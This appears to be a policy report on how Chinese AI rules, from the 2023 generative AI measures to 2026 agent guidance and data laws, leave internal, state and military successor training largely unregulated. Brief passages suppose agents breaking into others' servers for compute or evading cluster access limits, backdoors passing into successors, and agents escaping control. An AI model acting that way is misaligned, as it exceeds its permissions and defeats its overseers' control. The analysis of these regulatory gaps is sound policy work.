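# What China's AI Regulations Leave Out: Internal, State and Military Research

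## Who regulates AI in China, and the question of successor training

China has no single statute on artificial intelligence. General laws on cybersecurity and data apply to AI as they do to other software, and central agencies add narrower rules for particular uses, such as recommendation feeds, synthetic video and chatbots. Most of these rules cover services offered to the public. Far less law applies to an AI system that stays inside a company, a state laboratory or a military institute. This difference matters most for research in which AI systems train their successors, because a developer can do that work and benefit from it without releasing anything.

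Chinese regulators chose this piecemeal method. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview for legal practitioners, calls it a "small-incision" approach, in which officials write a targeted rule when a technology or risk appears and base it on the older data and security laws. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly observes that China has regulated each generation of AI as it arrived, through agency provisions rather than statutes. A provision's wording and legal rank both affect whether it can apply to a given piece of research.

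### The ranks of legal instruments

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text, China Daily, 2023) sets out who may make each kind of rule. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee adopts laws, which rank just below the constitution. Only a law can create a crime, set its punishment or restrict a person's freedom, and the legislature cannot delegate those powers to the government. Making a type of AI research a new criminal offence would therefore require a law.

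Administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. The premier signs them, and they can impose duties on companies and public bodies nationwide. The Network Data Security Management Regulations of 2024, for example, spell out duties under the three main data and security laws.

Ministries and other central agencies write many departmental rules, but each rule must implement a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without such a basis, a ministry cannot add to the obligations of companies or citizens, or expand its own powers. When a subject falls under several departments, they issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. Rules of different departments have equal authority, and the State Council settles conflicts between them. A rule with "interim" in its title is still binding. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*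 (2026) classes the interim measures on generative AI as a binding measure of seven national authorities.

The legislature can now pass statutes that let more bodies write such rules, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on that year's amendments to the Legislation Law. The State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party entity with only a nominal state identity, already had this power.

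Technical standards rank below all of these. Mandatory national standards, marked GB, bind companies in the areas they cover, such as the labeling of AI-generated content. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, are not binding, but Legal 500 notes that regulators and companies often refer to them when judging whether a product complies with the law. Much of their practical force therefore comes from regulators' checks, and a developer that submits nothing for checking may never be affected by them.

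Guidance documents include frameworks, plans and many of the papers that Chinese agencies call "opinions". They create no legal duty for developers, but they show what officials may do next. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, describes China's AI safety framework as non-binding but a possible preview of standards and even regulations.

The armed forces have a parallel regulatory system. Under the Legislation Law, the Central Military Commission makes military regulations "in accordance with the Constitution and laws", and these apply within the armed forces. NPC Observer explains that the commission's own legislative affairs bureau reviews military rules for consistency, separately from the review of civilian rules. A law of the National People's Congress can bind both soldiers and civilians. The premier and the commission's chairperson can also sign a joint regulation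 on national defence development, but a ministry acting alone has no comparable way to regulate the military.

### The regulators

No single agency oversees AI. Five bodies recur in what follows.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and leads on most rules for public AI services.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and is the lead author of the 2026 measures on ethics review of AI work.
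- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees policy on AI research and innovation.
- TC260, whose full name SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives as the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, sits under the CAC and writes many of the technical standards for AI.
- The Central Military Commission commands China's armed forces and makes their regulations.

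The agencies' relative influence has shifted. A history by the Carnegie Endowment begins with the national AI plan of 2017, when the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work and the CAC played little part. The CAC took the lead after 2020. By then hundreds of millions of people were getting news and entertainment from recommendation algorithms, and party officials worried about losing control over what those people saw. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, gained influence and pressed for rules that would leave companies room to catch up.

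This history partly explains why public release became the usual trigger for regulation. The lead regulator began by managing internet content, which becomes a problem for such a regulator when the public can see it.

### The main instruments, 2021 to 2026

The table lists the instruments that matter most for AI, with the date each took effect or, for guidance and drafts, the date it was published. Most of the dates come from Legal 500 and zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents. The dates for the three rules of 2022 and 2023 on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI come from *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), and the date for the amended Cybersecurity Law comes from *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026).

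| Date | Instrument |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law |
| 1 March 2022 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation |
| 10 January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis (media that AI generates or alters) |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services |
| September 2023 | Trial measures on science and technology ethics review (publication) |
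| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0; Network Data Security Management Regulations (publication) |
| 1 September 2025 | Measures for labelling AI-generated content |
| 15 September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 |
| 1 January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law, with a new article on AI |
| March 2026 | Trial measures on ethics review of AI |
| 8 May 2026 | Implementation opinions on AI agents |
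| July 2026 | Interim measures on AI services that simulate human personalities |
| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| 16 October 2026 | Draft revision of the catalogue of export-controlled technologies |
| 26 November 2026 | Draft opinions on data rules for AI |

TC260 issued the third version of the safety framework under the CAC's guidance, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. A consultation draft from the National Data Administration contains twelve measures on matters such as the lawful use of data for training, according to 光明网's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026).

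A general AI law has been on the State Council's legislative plan since 2023. At a planning agency press conference on 3 November 2026, officials promised to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The legislature's Standing Committee passed several laws at a session that ended three days later, but Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no AI law among them. The committee did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

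### Automated successor training

Automated successor training means AI systems do most or all of the work of designing, training and testing the next AI model, with little human direction. Recursive self-improvement means repeating this process, with each model better than the last at producing its successor.

Many writers do not distinguish between successor training and recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which could describe a single round. The distinction matters because a better model is not necessarily better at making models. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets out a test for whether a system has become better at making models. Researchers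 give an earlier and a later version of the system that makes improvements the same starting model and the same budget, then compare the resulting successors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 studies whose researchers claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 of those studies made this comparison.

A rule that applied only to proven recursive self-improvement would depend on evidence that researchers seldom collect. Regulators could more easily identify a single automated training run, which has a start date, a location and measurable electricity use.

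Neither term requires one program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the process as a research arrangement that can include AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. It also requires anyone who calls such a process autonomous to specify how much people still do, and at which points. This is sensible because "little human direction" could otherwise describe almost any arrangement.

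Developers already automate much of the work. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. In one experiment, the company asked AI agents to work on an open problem in safety research, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

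Anthropic judged that full automation had not arrived. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at better than 60 percent. Anthropic's figures describe its own product, and both the company and Clark have some interest in the answer. The figures and the forecast are still enough to make the legal question current.

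### Why public release is a poor trigger

A rule that starts to apply at public release suits cases where a company builds a product, then sells it, and the risk comes from customers' use. Successor training does not fit this pattern because it happens before any release, and the organization that made the new model can use it internally first.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organization that developed it. They studied American and European rules, but their description of the technology applies anywhere. An internal system may have fewer safeguards than a public chatbot and much wider access. It may read the company's private code, change experiments and launch training runs. How a company uses such a system affects which systems it later releases to the public, and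 how soon.

Developers already use ordinary models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that developers would deploy their most advanced systems inside their own companies first. Anthropic's charts of its engineers' output mark both the date staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and the date of its release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points to recent incidents at two American developers involving models the public could not use, and concludes that requirements that begin at public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research.

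There is still a reasonable case for the release trigger, because an official can open a chatbot and test it but may never hear of a training run in a private data centre. Kwon and Casper accept that outsiders can notice few signs of internal systems, and treat this as one of the main obstacles to regulating them. A duty to report could help regulators learn of these runs. California's law on frontier AI, for example, covers internal use and requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of it. Kwon and Casper find gaps in that law too, including undefined key terms and no independent way to verify companies' reports. A release trigger is simpler to enforce, but it leaves out the stage at which one model makes another.

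### Four test runs

To compare the Chinese rules, suppose a developer has a capable model and a large cluster of chips. Staff set the goal of building a better model for AI research, set a computing budget, and keep the power to stop the work. AI agents do the rest. They choose and filter the data, write the training code, run the training, fix it when it fails, and evaluate the result. The developer then uses the new model only for its own research, starting with the design of its successor.

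The same training could happen in four settings. In the company run, a private company trains the successor and uses it only internally. In the released run, the company does the same but later offers the model to the public. In the state-laboratory run, a civilian government institute trains the successor and releases nothing. In the military run, a military institute or its contractor trains it.

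Since the technical work is identical, any difference in legal treatment must come from who did it or what happened to the model afterwards. A rule that first applies at launch covers the released run, but by then the successor exists and may have spent months training its own successor. The contractor is hard to classify because it may be an ordinary company that answers to civilian regulators for the rest of its business. The following sections examine which of the four runs each instrument covers, and at what point in the work.

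## The 2023 generative AI measures and the exemption for work not offered to the public

China's main binding rule on chatbots and similar systems is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (July 2023), usually shortened to the Generative AI Measures. Article 2 sets their scope in three paragraphs, the third of which exempts unreleased AI research.

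### The three paragraphs of Article 2

The first paragraph of Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI technology to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. Article 22 defines the technology as models and related technology that can generate such content. Any model able to write the training code for a successor would meet that definition, but the Measures cover its developer only if the developer uses it to offer a service to the mainland public. Article 22 calls organizations and individuals that offer such services providers, and nearly all the duties in the Measures fall on them.

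The second paragraph gives priority to other state rules on using generative AI services for activities such as news and publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) suggested these fields could face tighter control through licences and assessments before launch. AI research is not on the list, so the paragraph does not refer laboratories to any stricter rule.

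Under the third paragraph, the Measures do not apply to industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies, related professional bodies, "etc." that research, develop and use generative AI technology without providing generative AI services to the mainland public. Because the exemption covers use as well as research, a company may build a model and use it daily on its own projects without falling under the Measures. The exemption sets no upper limit on computing power or model capability, and an exempt developer need not notify anyone.

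The wording leaves unclear how the exemption applies to companies that already serve the public, as Baidu and Alibaba do with their chatbots. If it applies by organization, any company with a public service would lose the exemption, and the duties on training data would extend to everything it trains. If it applies by project, the company would have to comply for its chatbot, but its internal work would remain exempt. The first paragraph supports the reading by project, because it ties the Measures to the use of the technology for a public service. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun also read it this way, describing the exemption as covering research, development and application that do not serve the domestic public.

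### How the exemption entered the text

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. In a widely circulated English translation, the draft applied to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, separately, to services for the public. Under that translation, the draft would have covered a laboratory that provided no services to anyone. Sun and Zeng (2023) call the translation misleading in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. They read the Chinese text as applying only to developers that also served the public.

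If Sun and Zeng are right, the July text confirmed a limit that the draft already contained. A side-by-side comparison by Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun shows the words "to the public" in both versions, although The China Project treats them as a July addition. The drafters actually changed the text by removing development from the activities that trigger the measures and adding the exemption as a new paragraph. This still made a large practical difference to companies, which no longer had to rely on a favourable reading of an ambiguous sentence.

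Technology companies were prominent among those who commented. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a later comparison of the two versions, Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes affiliated with MIIT. They think feedback from these groups and from legal experts shaped several of the changes, but they do not trace the exemption to any one company. Duan and colleagues also attribute the exclusion of research and internal use to public comments.

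The reasons for the exemption were mostly commercial. Duan and colleagues say it eases compliance while a model is in development, and also for the many enterprises that wanted to use generative AI internally to work more efficiently. According to The China Project, the drafters expected organizations to deploy generative AI widely in-house, and treating in-house tools the same as public ones would only have slowed adoption.

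Other ministries also had an interest in the result. The CAC issued the April draft alone, but the state planning agency and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which both promote the industry, also signed the final version. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC sent its two earlier rules on algorithms to other ministries before and after public comment. During that process, the market regulator most likely obtained a clause against monopolistic use of algorithms. The planning agency and the science ministry may have influenced the exemption in the same way.

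The drafters relaxed other parts of the text at the same time. The table draws on Sun and Zeng, Duan and colleagues, and the Library of Congress's summary of the final measures, *China* (2023).

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Work without a public service | No express exemption | Expressly exempt |
| Security assessment | All generative AI services to the public | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
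| Quality of training data | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months | Providers must promptly stop, remove, correct and report it |
| Users' real identity | Providers must require it | No such duty in the Measures |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases | No separate fine |

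The narrower security assessment also had academic support. Sun and Zeng reported in June that seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting it to services that can actually sway or mobilize the public.

### The duties on a public service

A provider's first duties concern training data. Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The Library of Congress notes that the drafters removed a sentence holding providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, but the requirement of lawful sources largely preserves that duty. Article 8 adds rules for data tagging, the labeling of training examples. Providers must write clear tagging rules, train taggers and check samples of their work. The draft covered only tagging by hand. According to Cai Peng's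 comparison, the final Chinese text has no such limit, so it would also cover tagging by AI agents.

Most of the remaining duties concern content and users. A provider is legally responsible, as a producer of online content, for what its service generates. It must keep out material that Chinese law prohibits, such as incitement to subvert the state, and take measures against discrimination. It must also label generated images and video, protect what users type in, guard against addiction among minors and handle complaints. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

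Officials can inspect a provider under Article 19. The provider must then explain where its training data came from, how it tagged the data and how its algorithms work, and must give technical help. These powers could help an official understand an automated training run, but they apply only to providers. The penalties in Article 21 are also limited to providers. The article refers to the penalties in existing laws and, where those laws set no penalty, allows warnings, public criticism, orders to correct and, in serious cases, suspension of the service, which cannot affect a developer that offers no service.

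Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* (Gong, 2023) describes both steps as due before launch. However, Article 17 does not state a deadline, and the older algorithm rules it cites for the filing allow ten working days after a service starts.

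Providers file or register through their local internet regulator, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the results. A company that trains or adapts its own model must file it. A company whose application directly calls a model already on file needs only a local registration. Each live application must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

The filing system has grown quickly. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed filings by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Measures took effect. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).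 The CAC therefore has a detailed list of the generative AI that the Chinese public can use, but the list need not include models that only their developers use.

### How a release reaches back into training

Article 7 covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Developers normally finish this stage well before launch, when they may not yet count as providers. A company that trains a model privately in January and releases it to the public in September therefore becomes responsible in September for data it gathered before January.

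A national standard shows how far back the questions go. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, supports the filing process. It is a recommended standard, so the legal duty comes from the Measures, but it gives developers a concrete list of what to prepare:

- Before collecting data from a source, the developer samples it, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. A second sample follows after collection.
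- The developer filters all training data before use and keeps records of data that it gathered or produced itself.
- During training, the safety of the model's output is one of the main measures of quality. The developer also audits its code and regularly checks the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.
- At least 90 percent of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed types of risk.

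A developer can test outputs after training, but by then it is too late to sample the data sources before collection. A company that plans to release a model therefore has good reason to follow the standard from the start. One that decides late to release may have to reconstruct its records, retrain the model or keep it private.

The standard allows automatic tagging, but it requires a manual check of a sample from every batch of data that teaches a model to perform tasks. An auditor must approve each item of data that teaches the model to respond safely. A developer whose AI agents had chosen, tagged and filtered all the data without these checks would not meet the standard at filing. However, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its more stringent parts amid fierce competition and rapid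 model releases.

The look back is also narrow, covering only the data and safety of the model behind the public service. No article of the Measures requires a company to report how much of the work AI agents did, or whether the new model is better than its predecessor at building models. If a company releases the fifth model in a line and has kept the first four private, it must account for the fifth model's data, including any text the fourth model wrote for it. But it has no clear duty under the Measures to explain how it made the first four, unless it built the fifth directly on one of them and an official asks whether that foundation model had a lawful source.

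### Who counts as the public

The Measures do not define "the public". While the text was still a draft, Sun and Zeng listed cases that this left unclear: a service licensed to one company for in-house use, a service open only to certain institutions, a separate version for each client, and a model that anyone can download. The final text settles some of these cases.

The exemption applies most clearly to use by a company's own employees. It covers enterprises that "use" generative AI, and one of its purposes was to reassure companies that wanted to use the technology for their own work. The exemption doesn't depend on the number of employees, so a developer with tens of thousands of staff could give all of them access to an unreleased model and stay exempt.

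It is harder to tell whether the exemption covers services for business customers. Article 22 defines providers to include companies that offer a model through a programmable interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. Gong points out that this may include companies that give access to a model without running their own service on it. The Measures clearly apply if a customer builds a public application on the interface.

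If the customer uses the interface only for its own work, the end users are its employees, and two parts of the text support different answers on whether the exemption applies. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's official WeChat account that supports exempting both internal use and one institution supplying generative AI to another. The China Project likewise treats applications for enterprise use as exempt. The opinion does not bind the regulator, but it suggests that a developer could supply a successor model to a few partner companies or institutes without filing. An interface open to any business that signs up looks much more like a service to the public.

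The Measures contain no special provision for closed trials. A test by employees falls under the exemption, and a test by a partner institute probably does too. If a company invites outside individuals, the exemption depends on whether a selected group counts as "the public", and the Measures set no threshold for the number of users or the length of the trial. A small trial might also lack the influence on public opinion that triggers assessment and filing, even if the other duties apply. A cautious company would file before opening a trial to general sign-ups.

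The measures do not make clear whether open-weight release counts as providing a service. Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can run it on their own computers. The national standard defines a service provider as someone who offers the service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A developer that only posts a file offers neither kind of interface, which supports the view that it has released technology and not a service. But Article 22 includes services provided by "other means", and anyone in China can download the file. A service also need not run on the provider's own servers, since the CAC's latest list of filings includes three that run on users' phones. Those are still services offered to phone users, though, and a bare set of weights is more like a component.

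The doubt matters less when the developer also runs a chatbot on the same model, because it must then meet the duties for the chatbot. If it doesn't run one, the duties fall on any company that builds a public service on the weights. Sun and Zeng warned that such a company may find some duties "difficult or even impossible" to meet, because many open models come without full details of their training data. They were discussing the stricter draft, but a company would have the same trouble showing the lawful origin of data it never saw.

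According to Gong, the Measures do not cover a service that a Chinese company offers only to users abroad. The company could train a successor in China and sell access to it in other countries without meeting the data or filing duties. The Measures do cover foreign services that reach the mainland public, and the CAC can have them blocked under Article 20. Duan and colleagues add that a domestic company that embeds a foreign model in a product for the Chinese public must itself comply.

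### State bodies

The exemption does not name state organs such as ministries, courts or the police. The "etc." at the end of its list could cover them, although the named examples are all associations, businesses and institutions without governing powers. Whether it does makes little difference for internal work. A ministry that uses a model only within its own offices offers the public no service, so the first paragraph of Article 2 does not apply to it.

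The measures apply to a ministry that offers a chatbot to the public, as they would to any other provider. Article 22 defines a provider as an organization or individual that offers generative AI services, with no exception for the state. The exemption for work not offered to the public names "education and research institutions," so a civilian government laboratory has a clearer position than a ministry. The measures do not mention the armed forces, which have their own system of regulation.

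### The company, released and state-laboratory runs

When a company trains a model internally, the exemption covers the training, the evaluation and the use of the model to start developing its successor. The Measures do not require the company to make a filing, undergo a security assessment or explain its data, however capable the model becomes. If officials took the stricter view that the exemption applies to whole organizations, and the company also ran a public chatbot, Article 7 would cover the internal training run and inspectors could ask about its data. The Measures would still give them no basis for stopping the run because of what the model might do in research.

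A training run for a model that will be released to the public is exempt until launch. The duties on training data, content and security then apply to the public model, and the company must show lawful sources for data that its agents may have selected months earlier. The company can also keep its strongest model internal and release a smaller model built with it. The filing then covers the smaller model, and the stronger one remains exempt.

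The state laboratory's run is exempt, like the company's, because the laboratory is a research institution that has released nothing. Public ownership does not affect the exemption. If the laboratory later opened the model to the public, it would take on the duties of a provider. Under the Measures, the three runs differ only in whether a public service follows.

### For and against the exemption

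Supporters of the exemption can point to the danger the CAC had in mind, which Sun and Zeng identify as the use of generative AI to manipulate public opinion and to mobilize people by spreading sensitive or false information. Text that never leaves a laboratory cannot do this, so public exposure is a reasonable measure of risk for that kind of harm. Rules on labels, complaints and minors would also make no sense for a model without outside users.

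The exemption also protects much harmless work. Without it, a university group training a small model to study grammar would have to meet content rules written for a national chatbot. Researchers who study dangerous outputs also need models that produce them. The China Project argues that grading systems by risk lets regulators direct limited resources to the most serious risks. The CAC already handles more than a thousand filed services, and adding every Chinese enterprise's in-house tools would create far more work, most of it with little benefit. Exempt developers are still subject to general data laws and, for some projects, ethics review.

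Critics can still object that public exposure measures only the harm that spreads through content. An internal model with a hidden defect, for example, may pass the defect on to the model it trains. The national standard covers such defects. Under it, service providers are supposed to look for backdoors and audit their development code. A backdoor is no less dangerous in an unreleased model that is writing its successor's training code, but the standard applies to providers of public services.

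The argument from research freedom also doesn't justify an exemption this broad. It is strong for the university group but much weaker for a company whose agents use a large cluster to build a model more capable than any on the market, and Article 2 exempts both. A narrower exemption could require researchers to report only the largest runs, which would add no work for most of them. Article 16 of the Measures already provides for regulation "by type and grade", but the grades apply to services, so the agencies would have to amend Article 2 or write a separate rule to cover a run that serves no one outside the laboratory.

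## Algorithm rules and general data laws

Four other Chinese rules govern AI in online services, covering recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis, content labels and AI companions. None has a research exemption like the one in the Generative AI Measures, but each applies only when someone provides a service. China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information have no such condition, so they apply inside a laboratory even if it never releases a model.

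### Recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), as translated by Stanford's DigiChina project, apply to the use of recommendation algorithms "to provide Internet information services" in mainland China. Article 2 defines recommendation broadly, including algorithms that generate content, rank or filter information, and dispatch work, as delivery platforms do with couriers. The duties fall on service providers, who must regularly check their models, data and results, set up an ethics review system and let users switch personalization off.

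Unlike the Generative AI Measures, these provisions do not limit their scope to services for "the public". An in-house model falls outside them only because answering employees on a company network is hard to describe as an internet information service. An AI agent that assigns tasks to other agents also falls outside them because, although it uses a dispatch algorithm, it serves no users online.

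The deep synthesis provisions apply under almost the same condition. They cover using the technology "to provide internet information services", in the English text of AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The technology includes deep learning that creates text, images, audio or video, so it covers any large language model. Although Arnold & Porter's *What to Know About China's New AI Regulations* (2023) describes the recommendation provisions as wider in reach, the deep synthesis provisions place duties on more kinds of organization. Service providers must verify users' real identities. App stores must check the services they list. "Technical supporters", which provide technical support for someone else's service, must keep training data secure and periodically review their algorithms.

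A laboratory with no users of its own could therefore take on duties by supplying a model for a company's app. Here too, the rule does not expressly exempt private research, which falls outside it because there is no service to support.

### The public opinion test

Both sets of provisions require filing and a security assessment for services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilization. The Generative AI Measures use the same test, and none of these rules defines it. The recommendation provisions refer to other state rules for the assessment. The main one, a 2018 regulation, lists services such as forums, chat groups, short video and live streaming, and also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilize people for a particular activity.

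The test therefore concerns a service's possible effect on an audience. A service that does not meet it is exempt from filing and assessment but keeps its other duties. Article 23 of the recommendation provisions also requires regulators to grade providers by their influence on opinion, type of content, number of users, importance of data and degree of interference with users' behaviour. The list is open-ended but omits a model's capabilities. A model that can design its own successor but is used by only fifty engineers would rank lower on most of these factors than a mediocre chatbot with ten million users.

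### Labels and companions

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to "Internet information service providers" that the recommendation, deep synthesis or generative AI rules already cover. These labelling rules have no research exemption, but a developer outside all three earlier rules has no duty to label. Providers must add visible labels to content that might mislead people and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels, and users must declare AI-generated content that they post.

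Text that one model writes to train the next needs no label while it stays within the developer's organization. However, the ban on "maliciously" deleting or concealing labels applies to every organization and individual. An agent that cleans web data for training might remove labels stored in metadata, but this probably would not count as malicious without an intent to deceive.

The companion measures, issued by five agencies on 10 April 2026 and in effect since 15 July, cover services offered to the public that imitate human personality to provide "continuous emotional interaction" (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Most of the duties fall on providers, and app stores must check that providers comply. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the draft covered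 all "human-like" AI.

Article 2 of the companion measures expressly excludes services for "scientific research", along with customer service and work assistants. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text (2026), the exclusion applies where the service involves no continuous emotional interaction. It would cover an assistant that helps chemists search the literature, but not a companion model that a laboratory develops in private. However, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that internal use and research would likely fall outside the measures because the developer does not offer them to the public. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* interprets the draft the same way for companies' in-house use.

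Two of the companion rules would matter for successor training. Article 11 requires providers to assess the safety of any synthetic (AI-generated) data they use to train models. Successor training could depend heavily on such data, but the duty covers only companion providers. Article 16 bars providers from training models on sensitive personal information in users' conversations unless the users separately consent or the law provides otherwise. This ban is not limited to the model behind the companion service, so a companion company would need consent before using conversations about users' health to train a successor, even one it never planned to release.

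### The 2026 opinions on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and MIIT issued implementation opinions on AI agents, which they define as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "implementation guidelines", and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as groundwork for a policy framework. The opinions are guidance, so they rank below the four rules on online services and have no penalties.

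The document's subject is still closer to successor training than anything in those rules, and its principles are not limited to public services. It makes safety a requirement "running through the entire process of agent technology R&D", as well as deployment and promotion, according to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism.

Under the opinions, developers should separate decisions that only a user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization and decisions that an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent does and to make the final decision. In a successor run, however, the user is the developer. If its staff authorize agents to choose the data, write the code and launch the training, the agents act within their authority even if none of the staff follow the details. The principle helps a user whose agent oversteps its instructions but does little for people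 outside the company.

For sensitive sectors and key industries, the opinions propose filing, testing and product recalls. Office work and entertainment would rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. The document does not say where AI research belongs. The three agencies do want developers to build agents that can take a scientific experiment from design to analysis, and software agents that can take a project from requirements to testing. An automated successor run needs most of these skills.

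Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) offers one explanation for this confidence. It reports that many Chinese experts think fears of agents escaping control assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down. These controls are useful, but a developer running an agent privately decides how strict they are and may have commercial reasons to loosen them.

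Standards may eventually add detail. AI Safety in China describes a 90-page report by TC260, the standards committee, that identifies 11 threats from agents, proposes eight standards, and suggests safeguards that include limits on autonomy. In July 2026 TC260 also released a draft standard for grading the security of AI applications. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), developers and operators would classify an application by its setting, its task, and its capability and autonomy, then assign it one of five security levels. The committee is taking comments until September 2027. Capability and autonomy are the right things to measure for successor training, but it is unclear whether a model used only to build another model would count as an "application".

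### Laws that apply without a release

The Cybersecurity Law applies to the "construction, operation, maintenance, and use of networks" in mainland China, in CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). A training cluster is a network, and the company or institute that runs it is a network operator even if no outsider can connect to it.

Article 23 requires operators to name people responsible for security, defend against viruses and intrusions, back up important data, and keep network logs for at least six months. Operators must also have emergency plans and report security incidents. How strict the protection must be depends on a five-rank scale, which CSET explains in terms of the harm a successful attack would cause. For a successor run, this means protecting the training data, and arguably the model's weights, from theft or tampering. Investigators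 could use the logs to see which machines were active and when, but the law does not require a record of why an agent chose one model design over another.

Some losses of control would also break cybersecurity rules. If a developer's agents broke into another company's servers to get computing power, the developer could be liable under the ban on network intrusion. If the agents got around access limits on the developer's own cluster, the developer might have failed in its duty to prevent unauthorized access. But agents that stayed within their permissions could design a far more capable model without causing any cybersecurity incident.

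The law's new article on AI, Article 20, commits the state to supporting basic AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that the article sets no detailed compliance obligations but provides a legislative basis for later AI rules. For now, Article 20 does not require developers to report work on a successor model.

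The amendment that added Article 20 also raised the fines for neglecting network security. The maximum for an ordinary operator rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan. The Library of Congress gives a large data leak as an example of the grave consequences that would justify the maximum fine. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy or telecommunications networks, can be fined 10 million yuan. These fines could still be small compared with the cost of a large training run.

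The Data Security Law of 2021 covers the collection, storage, use and transfer of data of any kind, so it applies to every training run. Developers must manage data securely, watch for risks and respond to incidents. Those that handle "important data", a category based on the harm that a leak or misuse could do to national security or the public interest, must also send regular risk assessments to the authorities. Under Article 28, people who develop new data technologies should respect social morality and ethics, but the law sets no specific penalty for breaching that article.

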